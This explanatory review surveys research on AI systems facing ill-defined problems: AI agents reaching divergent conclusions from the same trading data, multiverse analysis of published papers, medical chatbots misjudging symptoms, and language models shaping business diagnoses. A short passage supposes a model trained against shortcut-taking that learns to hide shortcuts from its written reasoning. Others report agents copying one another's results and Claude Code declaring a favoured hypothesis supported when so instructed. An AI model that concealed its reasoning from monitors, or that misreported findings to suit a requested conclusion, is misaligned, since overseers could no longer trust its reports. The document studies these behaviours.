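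Erdős Problem 728 needed a similar correction. It asks how large *k* = *a* + *b* − *n* can be if *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × *k*!, where *n*! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*. As stated, the problem has trivial solutions. If *n* = 10, *a* = 10 and *b* = 1,000, then *k* is also 1,000 and the two products are identical, so increasing *b* can make *k* as large as anyone likes. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a write-up of another of Aristotle's proofs, notes that requiring *a* and *b* to stay clearly below *n* rules out such cases. Aristotle's solution met a much stricter condition, with both numbers close to half of *n*, so this time the proof settled a meaningful version of the problem.

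### A penalty on the wrong text

The same kind of gap could arise when a company trains a language model. Suppose the developers penalise the model for taking shortcuts on its tasks and accidentally apply the penalty to the reasoning it writes before answering as well. The model could then lower its penalty by not mentioning shortcuts there, whether or not it stopped taking them.

Developers who counted only the shortcuts the model discussed openly would see the number fall and might think the training had worked, even if the model was taking as many shortcuts as before. AlphaEvolve's impossible scores at least alerted the mathematicians to a flaw, whereas a penalty like this would make the model's written reasoning less useful for finding flaws.

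## One set of questions about trading data put to 150 AI agents

AlphaEvolve's users could often tell from an impossible score that something was wrong with the problem they had set. Someone who asks an AI system to analyse financial data rarely gets such a warning. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents the same six questions about the same ten years of market data. Asked about trading volume, 90 agents found a rise and 60 found a fall, and both answers were defensible.

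The agents ran on Claude Code, an Anthropic program that can read files and write and run code. One hundred of them used the model Sonnet 4.6 and 50 used Opus 4.6. The data covered every trade from 2015 to 2024 in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of American shares. For each question, an agent had to propose a measure, estimate its average yearly percentage change, and test whether the change could be due to chance. The agents worked in isolation because in trial runs some had found and copied each other's results.

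Gao and Xiao measure disagreement by the interquartile range, which is the gap between the lowest and highest estimates left after removing the bottom quarter and top quarter of the 150. If the range is 0.43, the middle half of the estimates lie within 0.43 percentage points a year of each other.

| What might have changed | Middle estimate, % a year | Interquartile range | An influential choice | Share of the variance it explains |
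|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | +5.84 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Price impact (how far trades move the price) | −10.31 | 10.34 | Which measure of impact | 62% |
| Realised spread (the gross profit of traders who supply quotes) | +4.75 | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |
| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | Which measure of efficiency | 16% |
| Volatility within the day | +3.08 | 0.54 | Whether to take logarithms | 21% |
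| Quoted spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices) | −6.21 | 0.43 | Whether to take logarithms | 88% |

### Dollars or shares

The volume question was "Did daily trading volume change over time?" The agents that counted dollars found growth of about 6.1% a year, and the agents that counted shares found a decline of about 4.6%. SPY's price roughly doubled over the period, so people could trade fewer shares for more money. For example, if trading went from 100 shares at $200 to 70 shares at $400, volume would fall by 30% in shares but rise by 40% in dollars, from $20,000 to $28,000.

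The choice between counting dollars and counting shares explains about 95% of the variance between agents. Agents that made the same choice agreed almost perfectly on how to do the calculation. The interquartile range was 10.69 percentage points across all 150 agents, but only 0.25 among those that counted dollars and 0.11 among those that counted shares.

Statistical tests did not reveal this. All 150 volume estimates were statistically significant, so any single report would have looked conclusive. The agents named their measures, as the instructions required. A careful reader could have noticed the words "dollar volume", but would also have needed to know that counting shares reverses the answer. The agents could not ask anyone which measure was intended.

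Agents may make other choices that their reports never mention. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had agents try to reproduce a published study of immigration without its original code. The study's text did not explain, for example, how the original analysis treated 999,996, the number that marked a missing answer about household income. Each agent had to decide this and three similar matters for itself, so the number of respondents in the analysis varied by up to about 1,000.

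### Several choices at once

Market efficiency was harder to define. In an efficient market, past price movements should not help predict the next one. Some agents tested this with autocorrelation, which shows whether a rise tends to be followed by another rise or by a fall. Others used the variance ratio, which compares price swings over longer and shorter intervals.

The choice between the two explained only about 16% of the variance. Telling the agents to use autocorrelation would not have helped, because estimates from the agents that used it had a spread of 2.73, slightly wider than the 2.43 for the whole group. Those agents still had to decide whether to keep the minus sign on negative values. An autocorrelation that goes from −0.10 to −0.05 has risen, but its size has halved. Agents that kept the sign had a median estimate of −0.6% a year, and agents that looked only at size had a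 median of +1.6%.

In an earlier report on the same experiment, *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) also separated agents that measured price changes over one minute from those that used five. Once agents using autocorrelation matched on both the sign and the interval, the range fell to between 0.02 and 0.34. So the question had definite answers, but to get one, a user would have had to specify the measure, the sign and the interval.

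A precise definition can help agents agree. The quoted-spread question defined the spread as the difference between the best ask and the best bid, and all 150 agents found that it had fallen. The realised-spread question also described its measure but left open whether large trades should count for more than small ones, and the answers had a range of 5.28.

AI analysts can disagree even when they are told exactly what to estimate. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) fixed the quantity to estimate in advance and ran AI analysts nearly 5,000 times on three datasets. A separate AI auditor rejected about a third of the runs as invalid. In the runs that passed, analysts still disagreed about whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely. Some found a positive effect and some a negative one, depending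 on choices such as which other variables they adjusted for and how they combined election years.

### Review and imitation

Gao and Xiao tried two ways of bringing their agents' estimates closer together. They first gave each agent written comments from two AI reviewers and let it revise its report. The agents made large changes in response, with 42% switching a measure, but the interquartile range moved by less than 11% on every question. On volume, 41% of agents moved towards the middle estimate and 40% moved away from it. The reviewers had raised different problems with different agents, so the revisions had no common direction.

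Each agent then read the five reports that the AI reviewers had rated highest and revised again. This had a much larger effect. The range for price impact fell from 10.44 to 2.09, and the range for the quoted spread fell from 0.43 to 0.01. Within several groups of agents using the same measure, the range shrank by 95% or more.

The effect varied by question, however. The overall range for efficiency more than doubled, to 5.68, partly because two of the top reports used a version of the variance ratio that other agents adopted inconsistently. The range for volume stayed at 10.69. Two of the top reports measured volume in shares, two in dollars and one in number of trades. After reading these reports, 78 of the 90 agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Another 17 agents switched to the number of trades, which none had used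 before.

This exchange is hard to explain as learning. If the top reports had made a good case for counting shares, the agents already doing so should have continued. Gao and Xiao call it imitation, which seems right for volume. Price impact is less clear, since four of the five top reports used the same measure and 58 of the 60 agents using the main alternative switched to it. Some of them may have had a good reason, but the two measures capture different aspects of a market, so the agents reached agreement partly by switching to a different question.

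Agreement is useful evidence when people or agents reach it independently, because they are unlikely to make the same unusual mistake. Once 150 agents have copied five reports, their agreement adds little to the evidence in those reports. AI reviewers picked the five, and may have favoured methods that their own models tend to use. Gao and Xiao did not test whether this happened.

Independent agents can also tend to make the same choice. When Gao and Xiao gave the original task to agents running on OpenAI's Codex, 34 of the 35 that finished counted volume in shares. The interquartile range of their results was only 1.69, although the question was as ambiguous as before. Someone who reran Codex a few dozen times to check its answer would probably have been reassured.

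### How human analysts compare

The experiment copied a design used to study human researchers, in which many teams analyze the same data. Bertran and colleagues describe two well-known examples. Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Breznau and colleagues had 73 teams study immigration and public support for social policy, and the teams' estimates varied widely.

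The experiment was modeled most closely on *Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld 2024), in which 164 teams tested six hypotheses about the trading of European index futures. Nonstandard errors are the uncertainty that comes from researchers choosing different methods, whereas standard errors come from having only a sample of data. In that study, the two were similar in size. Feedback reduced the human teams' disagreement by 47% over four stages. In one stage, the teams could read the five best papers, as the agents could. But the human teams converged gradually across the stages, whereas almost all of the convergence among Gao and Xiao's agents came after they saw the top reports. The two experiments used different data and mostly different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

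The agents also considered fewer methods. All 150 fitted a trend line to their measure. Most of the human teams had calculated the change from one period to the next, which no agent did. Gao and Xiao suspect that their instructions, which asked for an average change per year, encouraged trend lines.

Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, found a similar narrowness when they gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the task originally given to human teams. The model's estimates varied less than the human teams', but on the more complex questions they were also centred on different values. The model rarely removed outliers or left out the opening and closing minutes of trading, as a fair number of human teams had done. Huang and colleagues take no position on whether the people or the model chose better. If agents do consider fewer methods, running many agents will tend to understate how much the answer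 depends on the method.

Alizadeh and colleagues got a different result when they had Claude Code and Codex each repeat the immigration project 20 times. Codex used about as wide a variety of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code ran nearly three times as many analyses as Codex. Both produced estimates broadly in line with the human teams' estimates. The difference may be partly because each run could include dozens of analyses, while Gao and Xiao asked for one estimate per question.

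The more worrying result came when Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to pick the results that best fitted the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but it declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from two. Codex went only from three to five. The instruction seems to have worked on Claude Code mainly by making it less likely to state in advance what would count as support. Without such a rule, it could draw almost any conclusion from dozens of mixed estimates.

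That is a problem of formulation as well as honesty. The question "Does the evidence support this hypothesis?" is ambiguous until someone specifies how many of the estimates must agree and how strongly. Merely telling the agents to hold an anti-immigration view had much less effect on their conclusions.

### Running all the defensible readings

Since neither review nor repetition showed which analysis was best, Gao and Xiao propose running all the defensible ones. The general idea, called multiverse analysis, is older than AI agents but used to take a lot of work. Their version starts with a published paper and its data.

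1. One agent repeats the paper's analysis and confirms that it gets the published result.
2. Another lists the choices a competent researcher could have made at each point, including some that it suspects are wrong.
3. A separate agent rates every option as valid, questionable or invalid. A valid option must measure what the paper makes its claim about, suit the study's design, and differ in substance from the other options. This agent also chooses the test of statistical significance.
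4. An agent runs every combination of the valid options for the four to eight most important choices, along with a few questionable ones that it marks as such.
5. Another agent checks the code, and serious errors must be fixed before anyone uses the results.
6. Two more agents look up what the paper's authors wrote about the influential choices, and report how often the published conclusion holds.

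The order matters most at step 3, where the agent rates the options before any alternative estimates exist, so it can't reject an option for producing an awkward result. Keeping the jobs separate also helped. Across ten papers, the code checks found five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy and about 40 other major problems.

A single percentage would be the wrong output for the volume question. If half the combinations counted dollars and half counted shares, the user would learn nothing from "volume rose in 50% of analyses". Gao and Xiao's rules label any option that measures a different quantity and leave it out of the count. The method therefore works best when a paper has already specified which quantity it studies. For an open question like the one the agents received, it would make more sense to report both answers or ask the user which quantity they meant.

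### What happened to the published conclusions

Gao and Xiao tried the method on ten unnamed papers from a leading management journal. They reproduced the original estimates in all ten and then ran 1,755 combinations, at a median cost of $56 a paper.

In nine of the ten papers, the main result had the published sign in at least 64% of the combinations. Statistical significance was much less consistent. Only two papers had a main result that was significant in the published direction in more than half of the combinations, and two others had no combination with such a result. The papers often did not mention the choices that did most to overturn a result. Five papers also gave a specific assurance about their methods that the data did not support.

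These percentages need interpretation. One paper's effect was positive in all 216 combinations, which is stronger support than an ordinary robustness check could give, although the effect was about half as large as the paper reported. Another paper's result was significant in 91 combinations (47%), but 90 of those also showed an "effect" before the event that was supposed to have caused it. A low percentage can also mislead, because a real effect may be hard to detect in a small sample.

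In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) later applied a similar method to 324 papers that reuse 13 natural experiments, such as legal changes that affected only some firms. On average, 25% of the defensible combinations of choices supported a paper's claim, under a looser standard of significance than before. For 16% of the claims, a single choice largely decided the outcome. The most influential choice was most often how to define the thing being measured, as it had been for trading volume.

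Some of the apparent fragility of these findings may come from differences in the data, so it doesn't follow that three-quarters of them are wrong. The agents had to rebuild the data for most of the papers and reproduced only 42% of the main estimates. Support averaged 41% for the claims they could reproduce and 14% for the others. Gao and Xiao also warn against expecting a result to survive every defensible analysis, since authors might respond by reporting only the checks their results pass.

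### Who decides what is defensible

All of these percentages depend on which options an AI model classed as valid. To see how much, Gao and Xiao had a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, repeat the process on the ten management papers. It reached the same overall verdict on six. For one of the others, the share of combinations supporting the main result fell from 78% to zero, because the second model classed every significance test as uninformative with so few treated and untreated units. For another, the share rose from zero to 38% with a different test.

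The two models gave the same rating to 66% of the options that Gao and Xiao could match. They agreed on 74% of the options for statistical technique, but on only 60% of those for what to measure and whom to include. A second model was therefore least reliable for checking how the analysis defines the question. For one paper, the second model never proposed an important adjustment. Pooling options from several models would help with such omissions, but it would not settle which options are valid.

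Human experts may be stricter than the models. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) used agents to test 20 papers based on an American cancer registry. The agents flagged 55 of the 579 findings they had fully reproduced, because some alternative analysis seemed to change a main conclusion. Experts reviewed ten of the flagged cases and decided that nine did not show an important change under a defensible alternative. The tenth needed further review. Ten cases are too few for a reliable error rate, but they suggest that agents can find alternatives much faster than they can tell which ones to take seriously.

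## Members of the public asking chatbots about symptoms

A person who asks a chatbot about a pain has to supply the data as well as a clear question, usually without knowing which details matter. The agents in the trading experiment all had the same data and lacked only a clear question. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well chatbots direct patients to care, cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

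### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well asking chatbots about symptoms works, with 1,298 adults in the UK. They first released the study in April 2025 as *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to a brain haemorrhage, each describing a person's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history. Participants had to say what the condition might be and what to do next, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance.

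The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use any method they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine. A panel of doctors had already decided the right course of action for each scenario.

Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that models given the full scenarios identified the condition 95% of the time and recommended the right action 56% of the time. Participants who used the same models identified the condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right action about 44% of the time. The control group identified the condition more than 40% of the time and did no worse at choosing the right action.

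Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told Science News that AI "has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it". This fairly describes the first result, where the score fell by 60 percentage points once people were involved. It fits the second result less well. The models chose the wrong action 44% of the time even when given the whole scenario, and involving people raised that error rate by only 12 points. Someone with a bad headache mostly needs to know whether to go to hospital, and on that question the models' own errors were the bigger problem.

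Danielle Bitterman of Mass General Brigham, who studies how patients use AI, suggested a reason in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. She said models learn mainly from textbooks and case reports and get much less exposure to the kind of decision-making that doctors learn through experience.

### One headache, described twice

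In one scenario, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. He has a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding into the space around the brain). Two participants given this scenario asked GPT-4o about it, and The Star prints both messages.

| | Thinner message | Fuller message |
|---|---|---|
| Headache | "Terrible" | The worst ever |
| Stiff neck | Yes | Yes |
| Light hurts the eyes | Yes | Yes |
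| Sudden start | Not mentioned | Mentioned twice |
| Trouble concentrating | Not mentioned | Mentioned |
| Asks what to do | No | Yes |
| GPT-4o's advice | Possibly a migraine or tension headache, so rest in a dark room and consider painkillers | Possibly meningitis or a brain haemorrhage, so go to the emergency room |

Andrew Bean, the lead author, told the newspaper that "very, very small words make very big differences", but the two messages also differed in a medical fact. The first participant left out the sudden start, which GPT-4o cited when it told the second participant to seek help. Without that fact, the message could describe either a migraine or an emergency. GPT-4o answered as if it were a migraine, when it could have asked how quickly the pain came on. It also had enough information to be more careful, since the first message included a stiff neck and sensitivity to light,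 which GPT-4o treated as warning signs in the second.

This pair can't show which difference changed the advice, because several things changed at once and a chatbot can give different answers to the same message.

### Where the right answer got lost

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. According to Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes produced misleading or incorrect information. The Star reports that about half of the mistakes seemed to come from what users had typed. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour but did not say where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, but the correct answer was gallstones.

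People also tended to give information a little at a time. According to a DHInsights article on the study, new details partway through a conversation sometimes changed the model's answer. In other conversations, the model focused on a term that had little to do with the problem, and the user only sometimes managed to redirect it.

Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the clinical side of the study, told the British Medical Association's magazine, The Doctor, that in some conversations the right diagnosis had come up but the user was no longer considering it by the end. This is a failure to take up a correct suggestion rather than a failure to formulate the problem well.

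Figures in DHInsights allow a rough estimate of how much each failure contributed. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per scenario, of which 34% were correct. That is 0.75 correct suggestions per conversation, so at most about 75% of conversations included one, and fewer if some included two. With the full scenario, the models got the condition right 95% of the time. At least 20 of the 60 lost points were therefore lost during the conversation, because the user left something out or the model misread what the user wrote. Up to about 40 points were lost afterwards, when the user did not adopt a correct suggestion.

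The true split could be more even, depending on how often a model made two correct suggestions in one conversation. But given what Payne saw in the transcripts, users' failure to take up correct suggestions probably accounts for much of the loss, so a better first message would not have been enough to prevent it.

Users do not deserve all the blame for the uptake losses. They listed 1.33 conditions on average, so they had to discard some of the models' suggestions, only about a third of which were right. The announcement *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) says that the models' replies often mixed good and poor recommendations. People without medical training had little basis for choosing between them. Search engines also return a mixture, but the control group still named the right condition more often.

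### The same facts in different words

Testing whether wording matters by itself requires keeping the medical facts fixed. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) did this with 61 questions from cancer patients, based on summaries written by GPT-4, and 147 health questions from Reddit. The researchers altered each message in nine ways that should not affect the medical advice. Some changed the tone, such as by making the patient sound unsure or dramatic. Others added typing errors or extra spaces, put everything in capitals, or swapped or removed the patient's gender. The researchers had excluded conditions for which gender matters, such as ovarian cancer.

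They gave the messages to four models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, and checked each reply for advice to manage the problem at home, visit a clinician, or get some further medical resource. Because a model's advice can change when it is asked the same question again, they also sent the original messages several times and measured how much more often the advice changed when the wording changed.

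The table shows the results for managing the problem at home, in percentage points above the rate for asking again. The last column covers advice that switched to home care when clinicians thought the patient needed more care.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly switched to home care |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Unsure language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
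| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

The dramatic messages had the largest effect but are the least certain evidence, because a small language model, Llama-3-8B, rewrote them and may have changed some of their meaning. A patient who sounds unsure about a symptom has arguably also given the doctor different information. The last three rows are more convincing because a simple program made those changes and could not have altered any medical fact. Even putting a message in lower case changed the advice on home care for about six more patients in every hundred.

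Overall accuracy on these questions did not change, so the models must have made fewer errors of other kinds as they made more dangerous ones. A test that reported only overall accuracy would have missed the problem. After the researchers added extra spaces, the models also made about 7% more errors for women than for men. Some gaps remained after the researchers removed all mention of gender and grouped patients by the gender that the model guessed.

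Gourabathina and colleagues then tried seven of the changes on more than 1,300 cases from medical exam questions and dermatology, some of them in simulated conversations. Diagnostic accuracy fell by about seven points whether the model read the whole case at once or talked to a simulated patient.

The method has some weaknesses. Llama-3-8B also classified the models' replies, although the researchers checked samples by hand, and clinicians' answers were available for only 80% of the cancer questions and 60% of the Reddit ones. Gourabathina and colleagues say their results show that advice changes with wording, not that a particular change will reliably shift it in one direction. Someone who avoids capital letters and exclamation marks may therefore get different advice, but not necessarily better advice.

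Including other people's opinions in a prompt can also affect the advice. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that GPT-4o performed fairly well when exam-style cases lacked one type of information, but became less accurate when the prompt included someone's wrong opinion, stated assertively. The first finding seems to conflict with the Oxford trial, probably because an exam case with its test results removed still contains far more information than most people type into a chatbot.

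### What has changed with newer models

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ were leading models in late 2024 but are now well out of date. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company had retired the version used in the Oxford trial, and that its newer models were much better at health questions and roughly six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. The increase in follow-up questions is the most relevant change for the less detailed headache message, though such questions could still be uncommon if the old rate was low.

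Newer models also handle rewording better, though not perfectly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, with one original and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variations. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% on that measure.

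Random slips alone would produce part of that fall, because a model that is right 97% of the time will answer four questions in a row correctly only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The exam also exaggerates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters less to someone typing out symptoms. But some of the cheaper models were far less consistent, and the worst of the 18 had a gap of 80 points between how often it got a group right at least once and how often it got a group right every time.

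The exam is not medical, and each of its questions contains everything needed to answer it, whereas a person's description of a headache often leaves out necessary information. A perfectly consistent model might interpret the incomplete description as a migraine every time, much as nearly all the Codex agents counted trading volume in shares.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on medical advice. It tested how well ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, judges how urgently someone needs care (triage). Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and each was presented in 16 different circumstances, producing 960 responses. The product recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but it underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies overall. It told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis,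 a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. It also overestimated the urgency of 64.8% of home-care cases, according to *CARE-Bench*.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also varied what the patient's family or friends thought. When the message said they had played down the symptoms, the odds of a change in the advice rose almost twelvefold in borderline cases, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. The size of the effect is uncertain (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). Unlike Gourabathina and colleagues, they found no significant effect of the patient's sex, though they could not rule one out.

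Clinicians wrote these descriptions in full, so the errors were not due to patients leaving things out. The errors, along with the 56% in the Oxford trial, suggest that judging urgency was still a weakness in early 2026, separate from any problem with how people ask. However, the test was designed to find failures, and OpenAI has since released newer models.

Clarity also affects whether people follow advice. *CARE-Bench* gives an example from May 2026 in which ChatGPT-5.5, in extended reasoning mode, gave relevant medical information but was inconsistent about what the user should do. This looks like the difficulty participants had in the Oxford trial, where they had to tell good advice from bad.

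### Invented illnesses and simulated patients

Participants in the Oxford trial were not ill and worked from a doctor's description. Ethan Goh, who leads a group at Stanford that evaluates medical AI, told the New York Times that people may talk to chatbots differently about their own health. Real patients could do better than the participants, because someone with a stomach ache can feel where it hurts and has a strong reason to get the answer right. They could also do worse, because participants left out important details even with a description to work from, and a real patient has no description and may be frightened or in pain.

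Simulated patients are a poor substitute for real ones. The Oxford researchers found that neither simulated conversations nor standard medical tests predicted the trouble people had with the chatbots. Real users may get bored or forget the right diagnosis partway through a conversation, which a language model playing a patient is unlikely to do. The same limitation applies to the conversational results of Gourabathina and colleagues and to the timetable experiment in which language models played San Francisco's parents.

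A larger trial in China may show whether ordinary people do better with different models. Its registration, listed by Veeva, describes 6,360 participants who use either a search engine or one of two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1. Those in the chatbot group answer the medical questions unaided, then consult the model and answer again. Comparing the two answers should show how often people follow a model's advice, including when it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. DeepSeek has released newer models since V3 and R1, so the trial will not show how well people do with the models of late 2026.

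### Chatbots that take a history first

Bean told the New York Times that users should not have to write the perfect question, and that chatbots should ask for information as doctors do. Doctors call this taking a history. In the headache case, it would mean asking how quickly the pain started before suggesting a cause.

Some online symptom checkers already worked this way before language models. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, a study of the free checker Symptomate, covers 116,890 completed sessions from 2025. Users could choose between a structured questionnaire and a newer conversational version. A questionnaire covers the details its designers thought of, so users don't have to guess which ones are important. The two versions are hard to compare, though, because users chose between them, and those who prefer a conversation may have different problems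 from those who prefer a form.

Google has tried a history-taking chatbot with real patients. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, although they corrected or added to as many as six. This partly answers Goh's objection, because the patients were real. But the study took place at one hospital, with doctors watching and no comparison group, so it can't show whether the patients were better off than they would have been with an ordinary chatbot or a paper form.

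*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), from Google Research, recruited 802 American adults, who held 866 conversations about their health. Some used a system that asks about the patient's situation, explains what to expect from an appointment, and helps list questions for the doctor in order of importance. The comparison group used a chatbot with minimal instructions. Both systems ran on the same language model, so the underlying medical knowledge was the same.

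The system that gathered information first did significantly better, both in ratings by clinicians who did not know which version they were judging and in patients' own reports. Safety was high in every group. The difference in performance is good evidence that how a chatbot conducts a conversation matters, even when the model stays the same. It is weaker evidence for history-taking in particular, because the system also did several other things that the plain chatbot was not instructed to do. The study also measured how well people were prepared for an appointment they were going to have anyway, while the Oxford participants faced the harder question of whether to seek care at all.

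Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between how helpful patients found a conversation and how highly clinicians rated it. A company that improved its chatbot using only patients' ratings could therefore end up with one that people like but that still doesn't ask the questions a doctor would.

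## Students and business owners using a language model to define business problems

A manager whose profits are falling may not know whether the cause is the prices, the product or the whole line of business, and each diagnosis points to different remedies. Simon would have called this an ill-structured problem. Managers can now ask a language model for the diagnosis as well as the remedies, and asking for the diagnosis seems riskier than asking for remedies.

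### Help with the diagnosis or only with the options

*More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* describes a randomised trial by the business school INSEAD with 305 MBA students. Given a short case about a company with declining profits, the students had to identify possible causes, list the company's strategic options and choose the best one. One group had no language model, another could use one only for the options, and the rest could use one for both the causes and the options.

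Students with a language model listed more options than students without one, whether they used it only to list options or also to diagnose the problem. This is unsurprising, since a model can add five more options in seconds. But the lists had less "strategic focus" only when students had also used the model for the diagnosis.

In the trial's registration, *LLMs in Strategic Decision Making*, Kim, Lin and Wu (2024) planned to measure strategic focus by the number and share of listed options that were strategic rather than operational. Roughly, a strategic option changes what a company does, while an operational one improves how it does what it already does. Two coders would classify the options without knowing which group a student was in. They would also record whether the options excluded one another, and whether each meant continuing the current strategy, leaving the business or expanding.

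A student analysing an invented chain of bookshops without a model might decide that customers have moved online, and list three options: sell the shops, build an online business, or specialise in rare books. A student who asks a model for possible causes might get high rents, slow-moving stock, too many staff, weak marketing and outdated prices. Each cause suggests its own fix, such as cheaper leases or better stock control. All of these fixes could help, but none addresses whether the chain should go on running bookshops. A student who diagnoses the problem before using the model would ask what to do about customers moving online, and would probably get answers to that question.

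The share of strategic options fell, but their number may not have. If a student goes from three strategic options out of four to four out of eight, the share drops from 75% to 50%, but the company has one more strategic option to consider. Each group also had only about 100 students, and an effect that appears in one group but not another does not always mean that the two groups really differ.

### Did the early suggestions act as an anchor?

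*More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* attributes the result to anchoring, in which the student accepts the model's list of causes as the definition of the problem and looks for options only within it. People also anchor without AI. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025) gives the example of Kodak, whose executives had done well by treating cameras and film like Gillette's razors and blades. They then treated digital pictures as another kind of film, and the company never recovered.

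The INSEAD researchers proposed anchoring after seeing the results because it seemed to fit them best, so the trial did not test it. Other explanations also fit. The causes the model listed may have been mostly operational, in which case a prompt about the company's market and business model might have removed the effect. The anchoring could also have come from the chat rather than the student's own thinking, because a model that has just listed five causes will tend to suggest options for those five. Or students may have thought less about the case once the model had given them a diagnosis.

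These explanations lead to different advice. If the chat is the problem, asking for the options in a new chat would be enough. If the problem is that students think less, they should write down their own diagnosis before they see the model's. A trial could randomise both steps.

There is firmer evidence that people accept a model's suggestions about how to set up a problem. In a randomised study by Herdağdelen and colleagues, which Zhang and Coston describe, expert analysts worked with AI agents whose preferences the researchers had assigned at random. The analysts followed those preferences in 86% of their choices about outcome measures, comparison methods, target populations and weighting. Some of that agreement would have happened anyway. If every choice had two equally popular options, for example, 50% would have matched by chance. But 86% is high for experts, especially when the preferences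 were random. The result shows that people take up early suggestions, but not that the suggestions then stop them from thinking of anything else, which the anchoring explanation also requires.

It is also unclear whether the less focused lists were worse, because a company with declining profits may need better stock control. Kim and colleagues planned to have peers rate the quality of the options, but only as a secondary outcome and if the budget allowed.

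*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* measured accuracy, which is closer to quality. In this experiment, 348 people compared startups and predicted which would be more successful. Using a language model significantly changed how they represented the problem but did not significantly change the accuracy of their predictions. Participants who used one also reported more information overload and felt less ownership of the analysis. This gives some support to the idea that students with a ready-made diagnosis think less about the case, although the startup comparison, unlike the INSEAD case, gave people the options in advance.

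### A problem that the university had already defined

The INSEAD students had to work out what was wrong with the company, but in a trial by Bocconi University and OpenAI, the organisers had already defined the problem. In *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026) asked 1,053 first-year students to recommend, in up to 180 words, how the university could make its alumni more aware of its branded merchandise and get them to use it more. The case gave the students figures on prices, sales channels and the university's alumni, who number about 144,000.

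Each class received access to ChatGPT running GPT-4o, a short training in causal reasoning, both, or neither. The training was a game of 12 questions about policies in an imaginary city. It taught students to set out a chain of causes and effects, explain why each link should hold, and say when it would not.

Twenty master's students marked the recommendations from 1 to 5, with three marking each recommendation, and didn't know which group had written them. Students with neither ChatGPT nor the training scored an estimated 2.09. Access to ChatGPT raised this by 0.86 to about 2.95, or from "limited" to "moderate" on the marking scheme. The training did not raise scores, either alone or combined with ChatGPT.

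The researchers randomised whole classes, and most conditions had only three classes, so the result is less certain than if they had randomised the 1,053 students individually. One unusually good class could have affected the result. But 0.86 points is a large effect on a scale that spans four points.

The training changed what the students wrote. The table gives effects in standard deviations, which measure how much students normally differ from one another.

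| Feature of the recommendation | Effect of ChatGPT alone | Effect of training alone | Markers gave such answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coherent chain of logic | +0.45 | +0.15 | Higher scores |
| Number of ideas | More than +0.5 | Smaller increase | Higher scores |
| Variety of ideas within the answer | Small increase | About +0.5 | Higher scores |
| Explanation of why an idea would work | No clear effect | +0.55 | Lower scores |
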